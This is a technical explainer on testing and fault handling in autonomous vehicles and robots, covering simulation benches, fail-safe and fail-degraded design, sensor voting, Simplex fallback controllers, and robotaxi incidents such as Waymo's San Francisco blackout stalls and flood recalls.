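| Easy | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
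| Hard | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, a camera system failed in the software simulation but drove perfectly in reality, while a depth-sensor system passed in the simulation but failed half its real runs. The camera model was trained only on real images, which may be why it failed on simulated ones.

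To find the cause of the depth-sensor failures, the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from sensing. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. Using the real car removed that error, but the camera system still failed all its runs on the hard course with simulated images, so realistic motion helped little while the sensor data remained artificial.

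A comparison of two test methods should consider where failures happen as well as how many there are. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the car hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place than it did in the real runs. An engineer who relied on the vehicle-in-the-loop runs to fix the car might have fixed the wrong problem.

The sample is small. If the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in reality and in simulation, there would still be about an 8% chance that all four failures in the 16 runs would occur in the same setting. The car also drove at only about 0.6 m/s, and all the driving software ran on a workstation. The experiment is good evidence that simulated sensing can reverse a test result, but it doesn't show how closely a HIL bench for a full-size car matches a test track.

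### What makes a test environment credible

The results above suggest comparing verdicts as well as images. A more realistic image may not change the verdict, as with synthetic fog, but a small timing error can change it when the car only just stops in time. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

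To validate the pedestrian test, testers could repeat some of its runs on a track with a soft dummy. They should count two kinds of disagreement separately. A run that passes on the bench but fails on the track gives false confidence, which can hide a danger, while one that fails on the bench but passes on the track is a false alarm, which mainly wastes engineers' time. Both counts matter, because a bench that fails every car never gives false confidence but raises a false alarm whenever a car would pass on the track. The track runs also have to be separate from those used to tune the simulator, or the bench and track results will appear to agree more than they really do.

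Testers also need to check the bench's timing. If rendering and transfer on the bench take 20 ms longer than the real camera does, a car travelling at 20 m/s loses 0.4 m of its margin in the test. A bench that is 20 ms too fast is worse, because it adds 0.4 m of margin that the real car won't have. Testers can measure extra delay and correct for it, but only if it is steady. In the small-car experiment, the simulator took about 12.5 ms per image, well within the camera's 50 ms interval, and commands reached the car about every 50.5 ms.

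Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct a wrong model. Suppose the simulated tyres allow braking at 6.5 m/s² and the real ones only 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the simulated car stops 2.6 m too early in every run, so it can meet a requirement to stop 2 m short of a pedestrian on the bench but hit the pedestrian on the road. A second simulator might not reveal the error, because it may contain the same mistake.

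If the bench and the track usually agree to within 1 m, a bench margin of 3.4 m clearly passes a 2 m requirement. A bench margin of 2.5 m is unresolved, and the testers need track runs or a better model to settle it.

The maker should also state the conditions in which the comparison holds. Track runs on dry asphalt at 10 to 20 m/s support bench results in those conditions, but not on wet roads or at 30 m/s. According to the review, UN guidelines also recommend physical comparisons and a justification for going beyond the conditions compared. An update to the simulator, the sensors or the driving software can invalidate an old comparison, so the maker has to work out which runs to repeat.

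### Faults the builders did not model

The main objection to HIL testing is that a bench can reproduce only the faults its builders thought of. At Pendleton, a bench with a simulated lidar would have caught the faulty update only if someone had thought to model false altitude readings.

The objection holds only for the simulated parts, because the real computer can have faults that nobody modelled. For example, the display programs that slowed the computer in Huang and colleagues' test van would also slow it on a bench, if the testers ran them. Moving the signal's entry point outwards adds more real parts that can have such faults. A real camera in front of a screen can overheat or drop images.

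Testers can repeat dangerous and rare events on a bench. Deliberately delaying a moving car's camera would endanger a real pedestrian, and even track tests with a dummy vary with the weather and the car's tyres. On a bench, the same simulated pedestrian can step out at the same moment before and after a software change, so any difference beyond the usual variation between runs is probably due to the change.

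Engineers can also add failures seen in use to the list of faults they model. For example, after a Zoox robotaxi drove into smoke, the company's engineers could have added a smoke plume to their simulator and tested every later update against it. They would still have needed sensor recordings from real smoke to make the simulated plume realistic.

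## What should the system do when a part fails?

Engineers have to decide how a device should respond to a fault before they can judge its response in a bench test. Switching off the power is the simplest response and suits many machines, but it would make a drone in flight fall.

### Stopping or carrying on

A fail-safe system ends its task and moves to a state of acceptable risk, while a fail-operational system continues its task. Many engineers also use "fail-operational" for a system that continues with reduced ability. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word for full performance and calls reduced operation fail-degraded. The paper reports conflicting definitions in the automotive literature, so a maker that advertises a fail-operational car should also state what still works after which fault.

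Cutting the power usually works for an industrial robot arm that is bolted to the floor, provided that springs clamp its brakes shut when the power stops. Without such brakes, the arm sags under its own weight. Even with them, the gripper may drop its load, and an arm that has pinned someone's hand to a table will keep it pinned, so people need a way to free the hand.

A car on a motorway can also stop, but its lane is a bad place to do so. A driver coming up behind at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, and may not see a stationary car from that far away in fog or beyond a crest. The hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car needs working steering and brakes, and a view of the lane beside it, for perhaps ten seconds after the fault.

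A drone has to keep flying until it lands. If its motors stop at a height of 30 m, it hits the ground 2.5 s later at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A drone with six propellers can often land after losing one, while a drone with four usually starts to spin.

A two-legged robot has to balance even when standing still. If its legs go limp, a body 0.9 m above the floor can land in as little as 0.4 s, possibly on a person. The robot therefore needs power and balance control long enough to kneel or sit down before it can switch off its motors.

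The response can also differ between a part and the whole device. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that steers electronically with two motors. If one motor develops a fault, it stops producing force, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. If the other motor can supply all the force the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If both motors fail, the car may have no steering. Each label therefore holds only for a particular combination of faults, and if the designers overlook even one combination, their claim about the whole system can be wrong.

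How the system must respond to a fault determines how much hardware it needs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) proposes a method in which designers decide, for each fault, whether a driverless car must continue its trip or only stop, and then check which parts that requires. Designers also check each direction around the car separately, because a car with plenty of working sensors may still be blind on the shoulder side. In the paper's worked example, which uses invented values, moving and merging functions produced more acceptable designs than removing parts alone. The cheapest design reduced the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55%.

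### The minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The name is slightly misleading because the condition is not always safe. A car that stops in a dark motorway lane as programmed may still pose an unacceptable risk. Stolte and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, equates the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 treats the two separately.

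According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal by the engineering society SAE, the draft UN regulation on automated driving neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires makers to report cases in which a vehicle reaches a "mitigated risk condition" but stops in such a place. A count of failed stops could therefore be low even if many vehicles stop where they are likely to be hit.

Sources also differ on what stops the vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that ISO 21448 does not specify this, ISO/TR 4804 assigns it to the automated driving system, and one published design uses a separate system. A separate system is the better choice if the main driving computer may have failed.

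### How much time there is

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time available for a response. ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains. The device has to detect the fault and finish reacting within that interval:

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

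If a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a worker's hand 25 cm away and a fault makes it ignore the command to stop, the interval is 250 ms. A monitor compares the commanded and actual speeds every 40 ms and raises the alarm after three bad readings in a row. The fault may begin just after a reading, so detection can take 120 ms. The brakes need 50 ms to engage and another 70 ms to stop the arm, for a total of 240 ms.

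That leaves 10 ms to spare. If the engineers wait for five bad readings to reduce false alarms, detection can take 200 ms, and the brakes engage just as the arm hits the hand. Texas Instruments likewise says in a safety document for one of its microcontrollers that the self-checks have to run often enough for the chip to reach a safe state within the interval.

In a car, the interval can be hard to determine. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side. If a steering fault accelerates it sideways at 2 m/s², it touches the lane marking after 0.92 s. But if engineers decide that the hazard begins only when the car is 1.5 m off course, the interval is 1.22 s. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticises current practice because engineers record the time of the fault precisely but judge the start of the hazard subjectively.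 ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide up the interval but, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), gives very little guidance on how to do so.

### Voting among sensors

One way to keep working after a fault is to have more sensors than the task needs. With two, the device can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. A third lets it take the middle value. If three altimeters read 66 m, 65.8 m and 0 m, the middle value is 65.8 m, while the average is a useless 43.9 m.

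For yes-or-no questions, the voting rule sets the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each of three sensors misses an obstacle with probability 0.001, reports a nonexistent one with the same probability, and fails independently of the others:

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed, per million | False braking, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports an obstacle | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
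| At least two sensors report it | about 3 | about 3 |
| All three sensors report it | about 3,000 | 0.001 |

The figures for two sensors come from the formula

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the probability that one sensor fails. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two sensors can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. With p = 0.001, P is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than a single sensor.

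That improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts, such as a burst of spray over all the lenses or a blown shared fuse. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three, the probability of losing all three this way is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Independent failures add 2.7 in a million. The total, about 53 in a million, is only 19 times lower than the failure probability of one sensor, and about 95% of it comes from common causes.

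Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps. With five sensors, at least three of which must agree, the independent term falls to about 0.01 in a million, but the common-cause term stays at 50. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 1%, for example with separate power supplies and different types of sensor, lowers the total for three sensors to about 13 in a million.

The 5% is an example, and a maker has to estimate the share for its own device. Formulas that combine sensors can hide failures with a common cause. Ferreira and Fallahi use one that resembles a calculation for independent failures, but they warn that it is not a probability model and that designers have to model common causes separately.

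### Models that make the same mistakes

Three learned models can fail together even if they run on separate computers with separate sensors. If their training sets contain hardly any people lying on the road, all three may miss such a person. They may also have learned from the same wrong labels. And some scenes are hard for any detector, such as a child half hidden behind a parked car.

Suppose three models vote on whether a pedestrian is present, and each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, the majority vote would miss about 0.03% of pedestrians, roughly a 33-fold improvement over one model. But if half of each model's misses are pedestrians in unusual poses that all three models always miss, and the rest are independent, the vote misses about 0.51%, which is only about twice as good as one model.

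Makers can reduce shared errors by using different sensors, training data and methods, including methods that don't learn from examples. They should then measure how often the models fail on the same scenes, because models with different names and architectures can still make the same mistakes.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, puts a simple, well-understood controller beside a complex one. Engineers originally developed it to try out new controllers safely on critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

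- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and normally runs the device;
- a safe controller, which performs worse but behaves predictably;
- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the device safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, this means switching while there is still enough distance to stop. If the safe controller brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 0.3 s to take over and apply the brakes, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 6 m before it brakes and 33.3 m while braking. If the monitor checks the distance every 50 ms, the car can travel another metre between checks. The neural network can therefore stay in control until the obstacle is 40.3 m away, when the safe controller has to take over.

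For more complicated movements, engineers calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller is certain to bring the device back to balance. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. This calculation was impractical for their second device, a wheeled rover with a camera and a lidar, so they used limits on its speed and distance from obstacles. They report that in both cases the fallback prevented faults that the learned component would have caused.

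*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of a Simplex design as limiting the neural network's authority, so that it controls the device only while the conditions for safety hold; the design doesn't prove that the network is correct. The monitor therefore has to detect when those conditions no longer hold. If it gets the distance to a pedestrian from the same detector as the driving software, and that detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor won't switch control away from the network. Simplex therefore protects well against bad steering and braking decisions, but it protects against bad perception only if the monitor has another source of information.

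Sharing hardware creates a similar weakness. Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one chip and kept them apart with a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor prevents a late or hacked neural network from blocking the safe controller, but a loss of power stops both controllers.

If engineers can prove only a small region of attraction safe, the monitor will often interrupt a neural network that was doing nothing dangerous. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers instead of one. The robot works out the safe region for its current situation and chooses among the controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a network trained by imitation was driving.

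### An independent checker

An independent checker has an easier task than a second controller because it only accepts or rejects what the main system proposes. For example, it could reject any planned path that comes within a metre of a group of lidar points inside the stopping distance. It doesn't need to classify the points as a pedestrian or a fallen branch, so it can catch some objects that a learned detector has missed, but it would also reject a path through harmless steam.

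If the checker rejects a plan, the car needs another one to follow. One solution is to make every plan end with a stop, so that the car can follow the last plan the checker accepted, as long as the road ahead hasn't changed too much. Engine controllers have used layers of checking for years. In an arrangement called E-GAS, the first level controls the engine, the second checks the first, and the third checks the processor.

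### Reducing speed in stages

A device doesn't have to choose between full operation and a complete stop. If a car can detect obstacles only at a shorter distance, it can lower its speed to match. For the car in the first section, which takes 0.5 s to start braking and then brakes at 6 m/s², the limits would be:

| Reliable detection distance | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|
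| 43.3 m | 72 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h |

The car could use the whole table on a city street. Driving at 30 km/h on a motorway is itself dangerous, so below some distance the car should leave the road or stop on the shoulder. A drone's stages might be returning home, landing at the nearest clear site, and finally descending where it is.

When images are poor, the pedestrian detector that Kees and colleagues built accepts weaker evidence of a pedestrian, which is a different kind of degraded operation from slowing the car or switching to another sensor. They reason that hitting a pedestrian is worse than being struck from behind after braking unnecessarily, because the car's body protects its occupants.

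In their experiment, the change increased the share of pedestrians found in 377 images. The share of the detector's reports that were correct fell in 25 images and rose in two. The adjusted detector still found fewer than half of the pedestrians on average. The team also showed that the quality monitor can run in parallel with the detector on a live camera stream, but they didn't connect it to a car's brakes, so the effect of the extra detections on driving is unknown. Under Stolte and colleagues' definition, a fail-degraded system must remain in a safe state, and the experiment doesn't establish that this one does.

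Kees and colleagues acknowledge that if the image were completely corrupted, the system would always report a pedestrian and the car would never set off. That is acceptable in a parking space, but if the image failed on a motorway, the same logic would amount to an emergency stop in the lane. The car would need a separate plan for reaching the shoulder.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a design for a car's perception system. Several learned models, using different sensors, each produce a list of objects. A "Function Monitor" compares the lists only within a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one model's output differs too much from the others on an object's type, distance or size, a voter excludes it.

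An "Anomaly Monitor" detects scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the design switches from the learned models to a simpler program that groups lidar points and uses fixed rules to classify each group by shape, with rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop. Both monitors also save the sensor data for later training, and a remote operator can step in if the car can't resolve the problem.

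The team tested the monitors separately in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first scene, they placed a box printed with a picture of a car in the road. The camera model detected a truck, the lidar model detected no vehicle, and the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar pose, and the car made an emergency stop. After the team retrained the model on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

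| Part of the design | What Aslam and colleagues propose | What they demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Function Monitor | A majority of several models outvotes a faulty one | Two models disagreed and the car stopped |
| Anomaly Monitor | An unfamiliar scene triggers a switch to fixed rules | An unfamiliar scene triggered an emergency stop |
| Perception by fixed rules | Keeps the car aware of its surroundings when the learned models fail | The switch is "not yet validated" |
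| Retraining | Recordings make the models better over time | One recorded scene stopped triggering the alarm |

The tests show fail-safe stops, but the fail-operational part of the design remains a proposal. With only two models, the voter had no majority and could not tell which one was right. The abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing", but the results cover only two scenes and give no rates of missed dangers or false alarms.

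The retrained model may have learned to recognise lying people in general, or only that person in that car park. Testing it with other people and places would distinguish the two. Once the alarm is gone, the car's safety depends on the ordinary driving software braking for the person, which the test didn't cover. The fixed rules might not help either, since a person lying down doesn't look like an upright cylinder.

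### When the protection causes the accident

The main objection to monitors and fallbacks is that they are extra parts, which can have faults of their own and can act when nothing is wrong. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a device unstable, and that communication between them adds delay. Jäger and colleagues say that safety filters, which correct each command instead of switching controllers, can also produce rapid, jerky corrections. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the emergency manoeuvre itself might cause a collision if other drivers don't behave as the designers assumed.

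A monitor can cause more crashes than it prevents if it makes too many false emergency stops. Suppose a car without a monitor has ten dangerous failures in 100,000 hours, and half of them lead to a crash. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures reduces the five crashes to 0.5. But if it also makes one false emergency stop every 100 hours, and another vehicle hits the car in one of every 200 such stops, the false stops cause five crashes. The total is then 5.5, slightly worse than without the monitor. With one false stop every 1,000 hours, the total is about one crash, well below the five without the monitor.

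Crash counts aren't enough to judge a monitor, because a low-speed bump from behind usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. Still, the calculation shows that a maker can't justify a monitor by its detection rate alone.

Designers can make false triggers rarer and less harmful. They can make the conditions for returning to normal operation stricter than those for leaving it, which prevents rapid switching. For example, the safe controller might take over when an obstacle is 40 m away and give back control only after the next 50 m of road have been clear for two seconds. Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that a brief sign of trouble only makes the car slow down.

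The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automated valet parking. A car that recognises damage or misuse must go directly to its minimal risk condition. But if a temporary positioning error only makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it has confirmed its position. These cars drive at no more than 30 km/h in car parks, so an unnecessary stop would do far less harm there than on a motorway.

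A monitor can also fail unnoticed, because a broken monitor looks the same as a working one that has detected no fault. In a car driven 400 hours a year, a monitor that fails on average once in 100,000 hours of driving is out of action for about 0.2% of driving time if a mechanic checks it only once a year. If the car checks it at the start of every one-hour trip, the figure falls to 0.0005%. The check should also cover the backup brakes or computer, since detecting a fault doesn't help if they don't respond.

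## How are fallbacks tested, and how have they failed in use?

A self-check before each trip can show that a car's backup brakes respond, but not that the car will use them at the right moment or stop in a sensible place. To test this, engineers have to cause failures while the system is operating, first on a test bench and then on a closed track. Most of the public evidence about failed fallbacks comes from robotaxis, partly because they stop where people can see them.

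### A fallback test campaign

Suppose engineers want to test how a robotaxi handles 12 failures, from a dead camera to a lost radio link, in eight situations, such as a quiet street, a junction, a tunnel and a motorway. Injecting each failure ten times in each situation takes 960 runs. FaultGene's bench needed 12 minutes a run, and at that rate the tests would take 192 hours.

In every run they record when the failure begins, when the car detects it, and when and where the car comes to rest. Some of the results might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

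| Failure and situation | Detection time | Reaction time, until at rest | Final state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera off, quiet street | 0.2 s | 14 s | Parked at the kerb | Pass |
| Front camera off, tunnel | 0.2 s | 9 s | Stopped in the lane | Fail if the other sensors could have guided it out |
| Link to remote staff lost, junction with dark signals | 5 s | 20 s | Parked beyond the junction | Pass |
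| Link works but nobody answers, same junction | Never | – | Waiting in the junction | Fail |
| Link lost and kerb-side radar off, same junction | 5 s | 3 s | Stopped in the junction | Fail |

In the fourth row, the car monitors its radio link and detects no fault, so it does not start a fallback. In the last row, the car needs the radar to check the lane beside the kerb, so it can handle the loss of the link only while the radar works.

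Twelve failures form 66 pairs. Testing every pair as thoroughly as the single failures would take 5,280 runs, or 44 days without a break, so engineers have to choose which pairs to test. They should start with pairs that a single event can cause. A power cut, for instance, can turn off traffic signals, disable phone masts and stop the chargers at the depot. They should then test pairs in which the second failure prevents the response to the first.

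Fallbacks also need testing in bad conditions, such as the strong crosswind that kept an experimental aircraft from reaching its abort zone in time.

Engineers check for false triggers by driving a car with no faults past steam and shadows and through short gaps in radio coverage, then counting the unnecessary stops. Recovery needs a separate test. When the failed part starts working again, the car should wait for fresh data before it moves. If the part doesn't recover, someone has to be able to move the car.

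Testers should judge where the car stops separately from the stop itself. They can check whether drivers behind would see the car in time, whether it blocks a junction or a fire engine's route, and whether a passenger could get out safely. They should also time how long the car stays there before someone moves it. That delay depends on people as well as software, so the company has to include its remote staff in the test.

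Remote staff can make mistakes, so testers should deliberately send the car bad advice. Companies that run self-driving cars and trucks say their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven such companies in 2026, reports that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

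Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the reply before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the replies.

Waymo at first declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and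 in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The often-repeated number 63 probably refers to these retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives it as the number of cars reported stopped in intersections, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the same hearing says someone had to retrieve a car 63 times. The second version fits the filing, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so the figure doesn't show how many blocked an intersection. The authority seems to have confused stops with cars when it said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

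### Overloaded staff or lost phone service?

CBS News reported that Waymo's cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed during the power outage. Two days after the outage, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had already suspected a loss of connection. A Waymo spokesperson lent this some support at the time by blaming delays on the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity", according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. However, Waymo's answer to the regulator blamed the number of requests and did not mention lost phone service.

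Both causes may have contributed, but a complete loss of contact is hard to reconcile with the filing, in which the cars eventually drove on after most of the long stops. Waymo also told Senator Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that works, the cars would have handled a lost connection more easily than a working one with nobody free to answer. A log of each car's signal strength and waiting time would show whether lost contact, a shortage of free staff or both caused the stops.

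Waymo's explanation also can't account for a stop that happened before the surge in requests. The company dates the surge to about 5 p.m. and describes no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units.

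Later the delays became more serious. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant to be the fallback for a car that remote staff couldn't move, but the same event overloaded it.

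The city had a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. A drill in which dozens of people reported blocked streets at once would have revealed this weakness without an emergency.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The company told Fortune (2025) that most active trips finished before the cars returned to their depots or pulled over. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at the March 2026 hearing the company apologised for being hard to reach, and Waymo's Sam Cooper said "we did not perform well". Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Testers should check the blackout setting for false triggers,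 for example by marking a region in which one signal still works but low sun hides its lights from the cameras.

### Why a fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet

Asking remote staff for help is a sensible fallback for a single car. If a tester switches off one traffic signal on a closed track, a remote worker answers within seconds and the car passes the test. Cars in a fleet share the same staff, so a surge in requests can delay help to many cars at once, which is a common-cause failure.

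Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 s to answer a request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks once every 120 minutes of driving. During a power cut, it asks once every 20 minutes. When the staff are constantly busy, the average time from request to answer is

W = N/C − T

where N is the number of cars, C the number of answers per minute and T the driving time between one car's requests. These figures are illustrative:

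| Cars in the area | Time to an answer, ordinary evening | Time to an answer, power cut | Cars waiting at any moment, power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 0 or 1 |
| 200 | about 0.5 min | about 0.5 min | about 5 |
| 800 | about 0.5 min | 20 min | 400 |
| 1,600 | about 0.5 min | 60 min | 1,200 |

Ten workers can keep only about 400 cars moving during the power cut, and each additional car adds one to the number stopped. This limit does not show up in the ordinary-evening column. With 800 cars, the company could nearly eliminate the queue by doubling the staff, halving the fleet or halving the number of requests.

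The cars could also stop waiting after two minutes and park. That would free the junctions, but 400 cars at 6 m each would need 2.4 km of empty kerb. A company therefore has to test the fallback for the whole fleet. It can have hundreds of simulated cars send requests to its real dispatch system and staff, then add more cars until the waiting time jumps.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on a normal day, because Waymo says the cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies, but normal days don't show whether it is enough at peak demand. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

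Other companies describe fallbacks that deal with the queue directly. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that if a remote specialist doesn't respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox told him that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when necessary. Both are sound designs for this problem, but neither company gave him test results.

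William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues instead that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had not needed human confirmation. Cars request confirmation because driving into a junction wrongly can injure someone within seconds, whereas waiting usually causes only delay. In an outage, though, waiting can also injure people, as the delayed ambulance shows, so the decision to wait should depend on how many cars are waiting and what they block.

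### Flooded roads

Fallbacks have to handle situations in which every part works, as well as malfunctions such as a failed link. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in intense rain and was swept into flowing water.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes a Waymo car that recognised water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" in this situation.

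This car would have passed a test that measured only detection. Testers would have found the fault by measuring the final state, provided they used water of several depths on roads with different speed limits. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and deceleration of 4 m/s² on the wet road, a car needs 49 m to stop, so it has to decide at least that far from the water's edge. At that distance, cameras and lidar can detect the water's surface but cannot easily measure its depth.

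On the day of the event, Waymo first restricted its cars' operation in weather and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not make the cars stop for flooded roads. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it described the final remedy as still under development. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo later had to pause its service in Atlanta after another car drove into a flooded street.

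In San Francisco on 18 November 2026, some cars had the opposite problem. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that another stood disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

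Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the mayor of San Francisco counted at least five immobilised Waymo robotaxis after a storm flooded the city. One passenger was stuck at a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane.

Stopping was safer for the occupants than driving into deep water, but it was a poor final state if the next lane was passable. A flood test therefore needs one lane flooded too deeply to drive through and one passable lane, with traffic behind the car. It should also include harmless puddles, because a car that stopped for all of them would block traffic whenever it rained.

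Waymo replied that it had monitored the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars and kept in touch with emergency agencies. But it paused the service only at about 11 a.m., after cars had become stuck. The city centre had its wettest 18 November since 1918, so this was a severe test, but it was foreseeable after the floods in Texas.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast. This fallback applies to the whole fleet and avoids having to find hundreds of stopping places in the rain, but it leaves a city without the service, possibly for days. Waymo can test the rule that triggers a pause by replaying old forecasts and checking how often the pause would have come before the first street flooded, and how often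 it would have stopped the fleet for a storm that did no harm.

### Empty batteries

After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stopped in heavy traffic and worsened a jam that lasted for hours. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) attributes this to batteries that "apparently" ran out, but includes no confirmation from Waymo. Witnesses saw cars that had not moved for up to 20 minutes. Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to get through the jam and remove the cars.

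If the batteries did run out, it was probably because the reserve was planned for distance rather than time. Suppose a car keeps 5 kWh for a 20 km drive to its depot and uses 0.2 kWh per kilometre. The drive takes 4 kWh, which leaves 1 kWh to spare. If the car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kW while it stands in traffic, the spare energy lasts 20 minutes. After 100 minutes the whole reserve is gone, and the car can't even pull over.

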